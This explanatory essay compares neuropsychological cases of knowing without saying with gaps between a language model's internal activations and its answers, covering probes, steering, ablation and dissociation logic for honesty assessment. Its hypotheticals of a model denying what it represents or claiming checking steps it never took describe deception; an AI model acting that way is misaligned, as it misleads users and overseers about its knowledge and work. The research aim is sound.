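# Gaps between what a language model represents and what it says

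## Knowing without saying, in patients and in language models

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Researchers can measure its output, which includes the words it produces and the probabilities it gives them, and its internal activity, the long series of numbers it computes before any word appears. The two measurements often agree, but they can differ. A model's internal activity can contain the right answer to a question while its output gives the wrong one. A model can also produce a fluent account of how it reached an answer when nothing in the computation matches that account.

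Any assessment of a model's honesty has to account for both gaps. A test that scores only answers can't distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that represents the fact but doesn't output it.

Neuropsychology, which studies how brain damage changes perception and thought, has worked on a similar problem since the middle of the twentieth century. Some patients respond correctly to things they say they cannot see or remember. *Implicit knowledge* (Schacter, 1992) sets out the usual terms: explicit knowledge is knowledge that people express as conscious experience and are aware of having, while implicit knowledge shows only in how they perform a task. For example, patients with amnesia may be unable to recall a list of words they read a few minutes earlier. Yet when they are given the letters TAB and asked for the first word that comes to mind, they say "table" more often if it was on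 the list.

### Three human cases

In 1973, surgeons removed a malformed tangle of blood vessels from the back of the patient D.B.'s brain. They also took out most of the right primary visual cortex, the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex, and D.B. lost sight in the left half of the visual field. When the Oxford psychologist Larry Weiskrantz and colleagues tested that blind half, D.B. denied seeing anything. So they borrowed a technique from animal research and made D.B. choose between fixed options, as Scientific American's *Subconscious Sight* recounts.

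Their first results appeared in 1974, and *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* summarises them. D.B. first tried to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, and his eye movements matched its position only weakly. When he reached for the place with a finger, the match was close, especially for larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance. D.B. had thought he was guessing at random, and his scores astonished him. Weiskrantz named the condition blindsight.

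To establish such a finding, an experimenter needs to record the patient's judgment and the patient's awareness separately on the same trial. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, describes a method that uses four keys. Two are for a forced choice, such as which way a spot moved, and two are for reporting whether there was any experience, however slight. With another patient, G.Y., lowering the contrast of the moving spot greatly reduced the share of trials on which he reported awareness, while his judgments of direction stayed accurate.

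*Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?* (Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz, 2007) used the same kind of double record with D.B. A small, faint striped patch appeared in one of two time intervals, and D.B. pressed a button to say which. When trials for the blind and seeing sides came in random order, he chose correctly 84 per cent of the time on the blind side while reporting no awareness of the patch. On the seeing side he scored 56 per cent, no better than guessing. Six people with normal sight and about his age averaged 57 per cent, so the patch was too faint for ordinary vision.

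The awareness reports were less stable than the scores. In an earlier run, which put the blind-side trials in their own block, D.B. was right 87 per cent of the time but reported some awareness on 80 per cent of trials. He compared the experience to a finger pointing through the screen and denied that it was anything like seeing. Such reports are one reason *Seeing without Seeing?* asks whether blindsight is really conscious vision in a severely degraded form.

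A different split occurs in prosopagnosia, the loss of the ability to recognise familiar faces after brain damage. People with the condition still know their relatives by voice or by name. Tranel and Damasio (1985), in *Knowledge without awareness*, showed faces to two such patients and recorded their skin conductance, which rises when an emotional reaction causes slight sweating. Both patients had frequent, large responses to the faces of people they had once known and could no longer recognise, but not to strangers' faces. Tranel and Damasio concluded that an early step of recognition still occurred without the patients' awareness.

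A skin response alone does not show that the information affects what the patient does. Behavioural tests are better evidence, and Schacter describes several by Young, De Haan and their colleagues. One patient performed at chance when asked which of two faces was famous. Yet the same patient was quicker to judge whether two photographs matched when the faces were famous, and took longer to learn to pair a famous face with the wrong name. A photograph of Prince Charles also sped up the patient's response to Princess Diana's name. So familiarity that the patient could not report was affecting other tasks. Another patient showed no trace of this effect. Tranel and Damasio's *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* reports the reverse pattern in some patients after damage to a different part of the brain. They identify faces normally, but their skin responses do not distinguish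 familiar faces from unfamiliar ones.

Unlike D.B. and the patients with prosopagnosia, who had information they did not report, the split-brain patient P.S. reported something that had no basis. Surgeons had cut P.S.'s corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to relieve severe epilepsy. After that operation, a picture flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, and in most people only the left hemisphere can speak.

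In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux flashed two pictures to P.S. at once, a chicken's foot to the left hemisphere and a snow scene to the right. P.S. then pointed to a matching card with each hand. The right hand pointed to a chicken. The left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls, pointed to a shovel, which goes with snow. When asked why, P.S. replied that the foot belonged to the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left hemisphere, which gave this explanation, had never received the snow scene, so it had no access to the actual cause of choosing the shovel.

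LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, describe another trial with the same result. The written command "stand up" went to the right hemisphere, and P.S. stood up. When the experimenter asked why, P.S. said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." Neuropsychologists call this confabulation, a sincere-sounding account of one's own state or reasons that does not come from the real causes. In *Interview with Michael Gazzaniga* (2011), Gazzaniga says that researchers began asking "Why did you do that?" only after many years of work with split-brain patients. The answers led Gazzaniga and LeDoux to propose that the left hemisphere acts as an "interpreter" and makes up a story to explain actions that began outside its awareness. The hemispheres are less completely separated than the early work suggested. According to *Visual integration across fixation*, split-brain patients can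 detect and locate things anywhere in the visual field, whether they respond in words or with either hand.

All these studies compare what a person says with a second measure. For D.B. and P.S., that measure was also behaviour, either pressing a button or pointing. Skin conductance is closer to an internal reading, but it is still a distant effect of brain activity. With a language model, researchers can record the computation itself.

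### One question through a network

Suppose someone types "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Answer YES or NO." The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer computes something from the lists for the current token and the tokens before it, and adds the result to the current token's list. The numbers the network computes this way for a particular input are its activations, as distinct from its weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one question to the next.

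After the last layer, the network uses the list at the final token to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program then picks a token, here YES or NO, and prints it. For a longer answer, it adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

A reading from the activations at any layer is an internal measure, while the token probabilities and the printed text are output measures. The probabilities count as output, even though a user never sees them, because the model produces them at the end of its computation.

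The simplest output measure for a yes/no question is the **margin**, the difference between the scores of the two answer tokens:

margin = score(YES) − score(NO)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that YES scores 12 and NO scores 13, so the margin is −1. Because probabilities depend exponentially on the scores, NO is about 2.7 times as likely as YES. At a margin of 0, they would be equally likely. The raw score for YES would be a poor substitute for the margin because it can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as noted in Oliver's Notes' online explainer *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, and the constant cancels out of the margin.

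The same subtraction works in the middle of the network. The logit lens applies the final scoring step to the activations at, say, layer 20, as if the network ended there. Suppose this gives an internal margin of +3, so that YES is about 20 times as likely as NO. Since the output margin was −1, the layers after layer 20 have turned a clear YES into a NO.

The lens works only if the middle layers hold information in roughly the format that the last step reads. A **probe** does not need that assumption. It is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property of the input or the answer. For the Canberra case, they would collect several hundred yes/no questions, record the layer 20 activations for each, and label each question with its correct answer. The probe learns a weight for each activation, and its score is the weighted sum. The researchers then test it on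 questions it was not trained on. If it does well, the correct answer is decodable from layer 20.

They usually report the probe's performance as an **AUC** (area under the curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen yes-question (one whose answer is yes) a higher score than a randomly chosen no-question. If three yes-questions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three no-questions score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the yes-question scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. D.B.'s 84 per cent is a similar measure because, if an observer has no preference for either interval, the share of correct choices is the chance that the interval with the patch produced a stronger signal than the interval without it.

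An AUC measures only ranking, so it does not provide a threshold between yes and no or the number of mistakes a given threshold would produce. A high AUC also does not show that the model uses the information, since the probe is a separate program that the researchers added. To test whether the model uses it, they have to change the activations and observe the output.

**Steering** means adding a chosen direction to the activations. In the example, researchers could average the layer-20 activations over many yes-questions, subtract the average over many no-questions, and add some multiple of the difference while the model processes the Canberra question. If the output margin rises from −1 to +2 as they increase the multiple, activity along that direction can affect the answer. But a large enough multiple may also put the network into a state that no ordinary question produces.

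In **ablation**, researchers instead remove part of the model's activity, for instance by setting one component's contribution to zero or to its average value, and see which abilities suffer. Ablation can also test an explanation of a gap. Oliver's Notes mention components that lower the score of a token already in the text. If such a component turned the YES at layer 20 into a NO, ablating it should raise the final score for YES. If ablating it changes nothing, the cause lies elsewhere. Perhaps the later layers never moved the information into a form that the last step can use, or training to refuse certain requests changed the answer.

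Both interventions have older counterparts in brain research. LeDoux and colleagues trace surgical removal and electrical stimulation of brain areas back to the nineteenth century. In the 1930s and 1940s the surgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the brains of awake epilepsy patients and could ask them what they experienced.

These tools support claims of different strength. A good probe shows that the answer is decodable. The answer counts as represented only if the model also uses it in the way its content requires. For example, a model that represents Canberra as the capital of Australia should use the same internal state when asked where Australia's parliament sits. The answer is reportable if the model can state it when asked. None of the measurements above settles whether the model believes it.

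### What is represented and what is said

With the internal side and the output side apart, a given piece of content can stand in five relations to what the model says.

| Relation | Inside the model | In the output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Represented as true | Affirmed | The model represents Canberra as the capital and answers YES. |
| Unsaid content | Represented | Left out | Asked to describe Canberra, the model writes about the lake and the museums and omits that the city is the capital. |
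| Contradicted content | Represented as true | Denied (or the reverse) | The model represents Canberra as the capital and answers NO. |
| Unsupported statement | No matching state | Affirmed | The model adds that it checked the answer in an atlas, and no such step took place. |
| Neither | Not represented | Left out | The model carries nothing about last week's café openings in Canberra and does not mention them. |

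The table compares what a model says with what it represents, regardless of whether either is true. A model that represents Sydney as Australia's capital and says "Sydney" is classed under agreement, even though it is wrong.

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. Only contradicted content can meet that definition. Unsaid content is not asserted. Omitting it can mislead people badly, and an evaluation may well want to catch that, but omission is a different fault from lying and needs a different test. An unsupported statement is an assertion, but the model has no internal state that marks it as false. P.S. was in this position when explaining the shovel. When representation and statement agree, the model asserts what it represents as true, and when both are absent, there is nothing to assess.

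An answer that contradicts what a model represents is not necessarily a lie. People with prosopagnosia typically deny knowing faces even when their skin responds to them as familiar, and they are not lying, because they do not believe the faces are familiar. A model may also answer NO because the user has asked for wrong answers as part of a game, so it misleads nobody. Or one component may have suppressed the token YES for reasons unrelated to Australia. To call the answer a lie, an investigator would need evidence not only of the mismatch but also that the model believed otherwise and aimed to mislead.

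The comparison between patients and models is limited, partly because researchers cannot study them in the same way. Researchers can compare patients with healthy people. Six volunteers were enough to show that D.B.'s seeing side was normal and his blind side was unusual. But researchers do not choose where a lesion falls, and it often spreads into neighbouring areas. Weiskrantz gives this spread as probably the main reason why only a minority of patients with damage to the primary visual cortex show blindsight. In a model, researchers can read every activation, remove exactly one component, put it back, and run the same question again from the same starting point. But models have no agreed normal state, so there is no healthy group to compare them with. A developer first trains a model to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and a user's prompt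 changes its behaviour again. If the model answers YES before the second stage and NO after it, the later training may have damaged its reporting, or it may have done just what the developer intended. Researchers therefore have to choose a baseline and defend the choice. The human definitions also depend on awareness. Schacter defines implicit knowledge as knowledge without conscious experience, but researchers cannot assume that a model has any conscious experience, so they can test only whether it can report the information.

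## What single and double dissociations can prove

When brain damage ruins one ability and spares another, neuropsychologists call the pattern a **single dissociation**. It suggests that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain, but in 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber explained why it doesn't prove this, and defined a stronger pattern, the **double dissociation**. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, trace the idea behind the double dissociation to the physician Bouillaud, who wrote in 1825 that two activities are separate if damage can disrupt either one alone.

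### The problem Teuber answered

Damage to the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. If the same damage leaves the sense of touch intact, the temporal lobes might serve vision and not touch, or they might serve both, with vision easier to disrupt. This is Teuber's reasoning as Davies reconstructs it in *Double Dissociation*. Teuber had in mind Karl Lashley's finding that rats lost the habit of running a complex maze after damage to more than 15 per cent of the cortex, wherever the damage lay, but could still run a simpler maze after losing up to 50 per cent. That difference doesn't show that rats have one brain area for simple mazes and another for complex ones.

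Damage can impair one task and spare another even when both rely entirely on the same resource. Suppose a healthy brain has 100 units of that resource, and task A needs 30 units while task B needs 60. Damage that leaves 50 units spares A and impairs B. No amount of damage can impair A and spare B, because if enough of the resource remains for B, enough remains for A.

A double dissociation is more informative than a single one because it adds the reverse case. Teuber's definition requires two patients with damage in different places. One performs normally on the first task and badly on the second, and the other shows the opposite pattern. Teuber called this "what is needed for conclusive proof" that a function is specific to a brain area. Later researchers, who were more interested in the parts of the mind than in their location, usually dropped the requirement that the damage be in different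 places.

Two memory patients show what the second half of a double dissociation can add. After surgery on both temporal lobes, H.M. could repeat six digits in order but could not form lasting memories of new events. The leading theory of the 1960s could explain this. It held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs and something more. On this account, H.M. had lost the extra part. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice then studied K.F., who had a severe head injury. K.F. could recall only the first of two digits but had normal long-term learning. When Shallice first heard of the case, he told Warrington that it was theoretically impossible. The theory of the time did rule out this combination, and researchers later changed it to account for such cases.

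Two patients can show opposite dissociations even when both tasks depend on one shared resource, if researchers only compare each patient's own two scores. In an example from Bates and colleagues, performance on the first task falls in step with the resource. Performance on the second barely changes until about 30 per cent of the resource has gone, and then drops steeply. A patient with 75 per cent of the resource left might score 75 on the first task and 98 on the second. A patient with 30 per cent left might score 30 and 10. Each patient does better on a different task, but they differ only in how much of the resource they have lost.

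Shallice's remedy was to compare the patients with each other on each task. In this example, the first patient scores higher on both, 75 to 30 and 98 to 10, so a single resource is enough to explain the results. If the first patient scored higher on one task and lower on the other, a single resource could not explain the results, provided that losing more of the resource never improves a score.

### Three assumptions, and whether they hold for a network

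Davies lists three further assumptions that neuropsychologists rely on to infer the structure of the normal mind from patients' scores. **Modularity** is the assumption that the mind consists of somewhat independent components. **Subtractivity** is the assumption that damage can remove or weaken components but cannot add new ones. **Universality** is the assumption that all healthy people have the same components, connected in the same way, so evidence from H.M. and K.F. bears on the same structure.

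Whether a trained network is modular is an open question. Engineers divide a language model into layers and smaller units, but training doesn't assign one unit to facts and another to speech, so an experimenter who wants to claim such a division has to find evidence of it.

Whether the subtractivity assumption holds depends on the intervention. Ablation fits it better than any brain injury does, because the remaining weights stay as they were. But later layers then receive inputs unlike those they had in training, so they may behave differently. Steering adds something to the activations. Further training changes the weights and may create a mechanism the original model lacked. If a model stops reporting something after further training, researchers can't assume that the training removed a component, since it may have added one that blocks the report.

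Universality holds perfectly for two copies of the same model, but little supports it for models from different developers. It may also fail for one model before and after it learns to follow instructions. Comparing two ablations in the same network is therefore better justified than comparing two different networks.

### Why one process cannot push two measures apart

Schmidt and Vorberg proved a mathematical result that needs none of these assumptions. They proved it for experiments on unconscious perception, and Schmidt and Biafora (2023) restate it in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*. In this field the two conditions are usually two versions of an experiment rather than two patients. A shape, the prime, flashes briefly, and a second shape follows and hides it. Volunteers respond to the second shape, and they respond faster when the prime matches it, which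 shows that their brains processed the prime. The experimenters also ask the volunteers what the prime was. In some experiments, a longer delay between the two shapes increases the prime's effect on response times but makes the volunteers worse at identifying it.

The theorem is that if one measure rises and the other falls between two conditions, the measures cannot both be monotonic functions of a single process. Monotonic here means that strengthening the process never lowers a measure.

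To prove this, call the strength of the process p, and write the two measures as

A = f(p) and B = g(p).

Suppose that A is higher in condition 2 than in condition 1, and B is lower. If both measures depended only on p, then p would have to be higher in condition 2, because f cannot give a higher value when p stays the same or falls. But p would also have to be lower, because g cannot give a lower value when p stays the same or rises. Both cannot be true, so at least one of the measures must depend on something besides p.

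The proof holds even if the measures have different units, don't follow straight lines, and are both above or below zero. It also applies to Shallice's comparison if the two conditions are two patients and p is the amount of the resource each has left.

The theorem shows only that more than one process is involved, meaning that at least two quantities vary, and both may belong to the same system. Researchers cannot use it to determine which measure reflects awareness. Schmidt and Biafora discuss an experiment by Koster and colleagues in which 24 trained observers answered several questions about a hidden prime. As the delay grew, observers more often reported a rotation between some primes and the shapes that followed, but their ability to identify the prime declined. Answers to two questions about conscious experience can therefore change in opposite directions. The same could happen with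 two questions put to a model, so a double dissociation does not require comparing an internal measure with an output measure.

### What a single dissociation has to assume

Most studies of unconscious perception have aimed for a single dissociation, in which the prime affects response times but volunteers identify it no better than chance. To conclude that volunteers had no awareness of the prime, the experimenter has to assume that the identification test is **exhaustive**, meaning that it would detect any awareness they had. An exhaustive test draws on every relevant kind of information and responds to every increase in that information, however small.

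*Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026) explains the second requirement with a barometer. An exhaustive barometer would move with every change in air pressure, but real ones sometimes stick until someone taps the glass. Suppose a report stays at zero until the underlying process reaches strength 5, and an experiment raises the process from 1 to 4. The effect on response times may quadruple while the report stays at zero, even though one process produced both results.

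A double dissociation avoids this problem because the theorem allows an instrument to stay still when the quantity it measures changes, as long as it never moves the wrong way. This matters for models because a printed answer often stays the same when the model's preference shifts. If a model's margin between YES and NO rises from −6 to −1, the model has moved most of the way towards YES, but it will still print NO if it always prints the likelier token. Researchers who record only the printed word, and not the margin, will miss this change.

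Both measures must also concern the same feature. Schmidt and Biafora describe primes that are red or green and square or diamond-shaped. When volunteers respond to the colour of the shape that follows, the prime's colour affects their speed and its outline does not. The other measure should then test whether they could see the prime's colour, rather than whether they saw the prime at all. Even the right question may not be enough, since a volunteer asked to identify the prime's shape might notice that one spot flickers only for squares and answer from the flicker.

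Schmidt and Biafora apply the rule to an earlier experiment by Schmidt's group. The experiment used an illusion in which one patch looks lighter than another, although its contrast with its immediate surroundings suggests the opposite. Volunteers' judgments of lightness followed the illusion, while the effect on response times followed the contrast. The group had concluded that conscious vision and response activation were separate. But the volunteers could easily have judged the contrast correctly if asked, so the experiment had separated two visible features. Schmidt and Biafora call the original conclusion exaggerated.

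Comparing a probe's output with a model's answer can fail in the same way. Suppose a probe predicts whether Canberra is Australia's capital, and researchers ask the model how sure it is of its answer. A mismatch would not show that the model represents a fact about Canberra that it doesn't report, because the probe's prediction is about the capital and the researchers' question is about the model's confidence.

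### When the sign of a measure is unknown

The theorem assumes that both measures rise as the process strengthens. If one of them falls instead, changing that single process can move the measures in opposite directions. In simulations that Davies describes, Kello and colleagues varied a single setting of a trained network, a multiplier on the inputs to its internal units. At low values the network did better on new items than on exceptions to the rules it had learned, and at high values it did better on the exceptions.

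Psychologists often know what a high score indicates, since more correct answers mean better performance. But a researcher who finds a direction in a network's activations without using labelled examples can't tell at first whether a high value means "true" or "false".

Dunn and Kirsner's **reversed association** deals with this case. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, define it as a pattern in which two measures move in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. For example, three conditions might give scores of 10 and 10, then 20 and 20, then 30 and 15. Both scores rise from the first condition to the second, but from the second to the third, one rises and the other falls.

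If a single process drove both measures, and each measure either never fell or never rose as the process strengthened, the measures could not move in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another. The three conditions show both patterns, so they rule out a single process of this kind, even if we don't know whether each measure rises or falls with it. This argument needs a third condition because two conditions allow only one comparison.

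A reversed association shows that there is more than one process, but not that the processes vary independently of each other. Dunn and Kirsner also held that only independent processes can produce one, but Kadlec and van Rooij disprove this with a counter-example. One process has strength p and a second has strength −p², so the first completely determines the second. One task's score is the sum of the two, p − p², which is 0.16 when p is 0.2, 0.25 when p is 0.5, and 0.16 again when p is 0.8. Another task's score is simply p. As p increases, both scores rise at first, and then one falls while the other keeps rising, which is a reversed association.

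### Objections

In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater objects to inferring separate systems from a double dissociation. One athlete gets blisters from throwing the javelin and another from putting the shot. The blisters are on different parts of the hand, so each athlete can still do the other's event. An observer who couldn't see their bodies might infer separate motor systems for the two events, but both use nearly the whole body and differ only in where the javelin or shot presses on the skin. Likewise, one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, even though people digest both foods with the same system.

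Chater's examples are consistent with the theorem. The athletes' results imply two quantities, which are the condition of the skin at two places on the hand. Two quantities don't necessarily mean two large, self-contained systems. For some purposes, a small difference is also the interesting one. If a language model used the same components to state a fact as to use it in other ways, except for one tiny component that put the fact into words, someone studying the model's honesty would want to find that component.

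Another of Chater's examples is harder to answer, because the two tasks can normally use the same parts. People usually stand up and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. With an injured right hand, they can pick fruit with the left but can't write. With injured legs, they can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The tasks dissociate because they have different back-up strategies. The same could happen in an ablated network if another component can take over in one task but not in the other. The experiment would then show how the network works when damaged, which may differ from how it normally works.

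Researchers have also produced double dissociations in artificial networks whose structure they knew. David Plaut trained a network to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. One set of connections produced an initial estimate of the meaning, and a set of feedback connections refined it. All the connections took part in reading every word. When Plaut removed 20 per cent of the connections leading from the spelling, the network did much worse on abstract words than on concrete ones. When he removed 70 per cent of the feedback connections, it did worse on concrete words. Davies explains that concrete words have more features of meaning, so during training the network learned to rely more on feedback for them. The lesions revealed two pathways with different functions, but neither was a module for one type of word.

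Plunkett and Bandelow took a single-route network that had learned plurals and past tenses almost perfectly and made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1 per cent of its connections. By their strictest definition, 126 copies kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, and one copy did the reverse. Together these copies form a double dissociation, even though the network had no separate parts for the two kinds of verb. Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes such cases as the expected tails of a bell curve. Anyone who searches through thousands of damaged networks, or thousands of patients, will find some extreme pairs.

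How surprising a pair of scores is depends on how strongly the two are normally correlated. Bates and colleagues point out that a patient with two moderate scores can be more unusual than one with two extreme scores, if people who do well on one task nearly always do well on the other. An experimenter should therefore estimate how often a gap of a given size occurs in comparable cases. This is easy with a network, because the researcher can make as many random lesions as necessary.

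*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports a case study in which researchers systematically damaged a simple electrical system. They concluded that even when a system is made of modules, double dissociations will typically not reveal what the modules are.

In *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993) tried to explain why some patients who cannot recognise faces still react to familiar ones. The usual explanation was that these patients' face-recognition system still worked but had lost its connection to the systems behind conscious awareness. Farah and colleagues proposed instead that the face system itself was damaged but not destroyed, and that indirect tests can detect what remains. They built a simple network that recognised faces, then damaged the part that handled vision. The damaged network still showed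 covert recognition in three kinds of task, although it had no separate awareness system that could have been disconnected.

Their model explains a single dissociation well. It has more trouble with patients who show the reverse pattern and recognise faces without the usual skin response, because a weakened face system should affect naming first. In those patients, though, the damage may lie between recognising a face and sweating. That would be a second quantity, as the theorem requires, but it would tell us about emotional reactions rather than awareness.

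### The cautious witness

In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Phillips argues that even blindsight does not separate performance from awareness. On this view, patients see dimly and strangely in the blind half of the visual field but are reluctant to call it seeing.

The argument uses signal detection theory to show how one signal can produce both denials and good performance. In this theory, a yes/no report depends on the strength of an internal signal and on the **criterion**, the level the signal has to reach before the person says yes. Suppose the signal varies from moment to moment in a bell curve even when nothing is there, and a flash raises it by 1.5 standard deviations on average. A very cautious person might say yes only when the signal is 2.75 standard deviations above its average without a flash, and would then report about 11 per cent of flashes. But in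 a choice between two intervals, like D.B.'s, the same person would be right about 86 per cent of the time, because picking the interval with the stronger signal needs no criterion.

The patient G.Y. used such a criterion. On the standard scale, where 0 means no bias, Azzopardi and Cowey measured it at about 2 when G.Y. answered yes or no and about 0 when G.Y. chose between intervals. For moving stimuli, the two tests gave matching estimates of G.Y.'s sensitivity, as Phillips's account predicts. For stationary stimuli, G.Y. seemed more sensitive when choosing between intervals than when answering yes or no. Phillips attributes this difference to a criterion that shifts from trial to trial, which makes yes/no performance look worse than the signal would allow.

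Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that caution does not fully explain blindsight. Persaud and colleagues weakened the stimuli on G.Y.'s seeing side until he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the seeing side and 3 per cent on the blind side. Yet he bet money on his answers as often on the blind side as on the seeing side, so he was not generally cautious about his blind-side answers. His bets also tracked his correct answers less closely on the blind side. Phillips responds that equal performance does not imply equal experience, since a colour-blind driver can read a traffic light from the position of the lamp.

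Michel and Lau also ask why the criterion should be unstable for still objects but not for moving ones. They suggest that G.Y. had no conscious experience of the still objects that could have kept it stable. They think the brain may have a perceptual criterion that determines whether a signal leads to any experience at all, separate from the response criterion that determines what the person says. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these two criteria.

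Whether G.Y. consciously sees anything is unsettled, but the same reasoning about the criterion applies to a machine. This reasoning also limits what a double dissociation can show about reports. If one condition strengthens the signal but raises the criterion even more, choices become more accurate while reports become rarer. This is a double dissociation, and the theorem correctly implies a second quantity, but that quantity is only the person's willingness to say yes.

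### Davies's defence

Davies accepts that no double dissociation logically implies separate modules, but denies that neuropsychologists ever needed it to. Like other scientists, they ask which available theory best explains the evidence. Plaut's network and others like it gave them more theories to compare. Weiskrantz had made much the same point about Teuber's proof, calling it "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

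Davies shows how this works with a simplified two-part brain. Suppose a single-route theory gives a probability of 0.001 that two patients will show a double dissociation. Under a two-route theory, the probability is also 0.001 if both routes are spread across the whole brain. If each route has its own location, the probability is 0.1 when the patients' damage is in different places and 0 when it is in the same place. Assume that spread and localized routes are equally likely, and that the damage is equally likely to be in the same place or in different places. The two-route theory then gives an average probability of 0.0255, so observing the double dissociation multiplies the odds in favour of two routes by 25.5. If a scan shows that the damage is in different places, the factor rises to 50.5, which is a good reason to keep the clause about location in Teuber's definition.

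The numbers are invented, and strong evidence for a single route can outweigh even a large factor. If a single route was 100 times as likely to begin with, it is still about twice as likely after a factor of 50.5. Davies's calculation also assumes that the routes are in the same places in both patients. This is true of two copies of one network, and researchers can estimate the other probabilities by damaging the copies many times. Davies uses Plunkett and Bandelow's results to estimate that the chance of a double dissociation between regular and irregular verbs in their single-route network is about 1.3 in a million.

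Chater reaches a similar conclusion. He rejects double dissociation as a general rule of inference but accepts that evidence from patients can count strongly against a theory. Even a single dissociation can do so if a whole class of models cannot reproduce it.

### A probe that beats the answer

Suppose a probe recovers correct answers from a model's activations more reliably than the model gives them. This is a single dissociation, in which the internal measure does well and the output measure does badly. It does not prove that the model knows the answers and fails to say them, because both measures could depend on the same evidence signal, with the probe being more sensitive to it.

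A large gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's can arise even when both rely on the same evidence and the model has no second store of answers. For example, a network might carry a single quantity, the evidence that the answer is yes, which is two units higher when the answer is yes than when it is no. If the probe reads this quantity with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and the model's output step reads it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4, the probe's AUC is about 0.92 and the output margin's AUC is about 0.64.

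A cautious criterion can produce a gap even without noise. If the output step subtracted 4 from the evidence on every question, the Canberra example's internal margin of +3 would become its output margin of −1, and the model would answer NO to many questions for which its evidence favoured YES. Researchers can check for this by comparing AUCs instead of printed answers, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the AUC. A forced choice similarly bypasses a patient's reluctance to say yes.

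Schmidt and colleagues note that researchers who argue from one measure outperforming another need a common scale and must also assume that the direct measure (here, the answer) is at least as sensitive to the information as the indirect one (the probe). Comparing AUCs supplies the scale but doesn't justify the assumption. That assumption is hard to defend because the researchers trained the probe on labelled answers to extract this one piece of information, while the model's output step has to score every possible next word.

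To rule out a single evidence signal, researchers would need to show, on the same questions, that the probe's AUC rises from one condition to another while the margin's AUC falls. They would also have to use the same probe in both conditions, since retraining it would change the measuring instrument along with the model.

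## When an internal signal counts as a representation

Anyone who claims that a model represents one thing and says another has to show that the model does represent the first thing. If a probe finds the right answer in the activations but the model never uses it, there is nothing for the output to contradict. This is easy to miss because in the weakest sense of "representation", which *Use and usability* (2026) sets out, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the information affects behaviour. In this sense, a person's heart rate would represent how excited they are.

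### Four claims about one proposition

Take the proposition that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and call it p. A researcher who has looked inside a model might claim any of the following:

- **p is decodable:** a trained reader can recover p from the activations.
- **The model uses p:** changing this information changes what the model does on tasks where p matters.
- **The model treats p as true:** it relies on p as a fact, and not as something it is only supposing or quoting.
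- **The model believes p:** it treats p as true consistently, however someone words the question and whatever the task.

A probe can recover information from a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Suppose that after a model has been trained, a researcher assigns every city a random colour, and Canberra gets green. A large probe can learn to recover "Canberra is green", because the activations identify the city and the probe can memorise the colours. The model can't be using this information, since the researcher made it up after training.

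A model can also use a proposition without treating it as true. If a user asks for a story in which Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model needs that proposition to send the fictional prime minister to the right city. It still answers Canberra when asked for the real capital.

A model might answer YES when asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and plan a visit to parliament accordingly, but also mark "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" as true. It treats a claim as true each time, but no single belief is consistent with both answers.

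### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science and explains how to test them in a network. The conditions apply to any property of the input, which here is truth, measured with a truth probe that separates the activations for true statements from those for false ones.

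The **information** condition requires the activations to carry information about the property. In symbols, the information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z at the start and H(Z | h) is what remains for someone who has the activations. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty. If half the statements are true, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected error of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about truth. A probe that works on new statements is therefore enough to meet this condition.

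The **use** condition requires the model to use that information for its task. To test it, researchers remove the information, leave the activations otherwise unchanged, and see whether performance gets worse. Later layers may not read the information in the way the probe does, so Harding requires the removal to work against every plausible probe, not only the one the researchers trained. Removal can also erase other properties that the same activations carry. If removing "truth" also removes whether the sentence contains "not", performance may get worse for reasons unrelated to truth.

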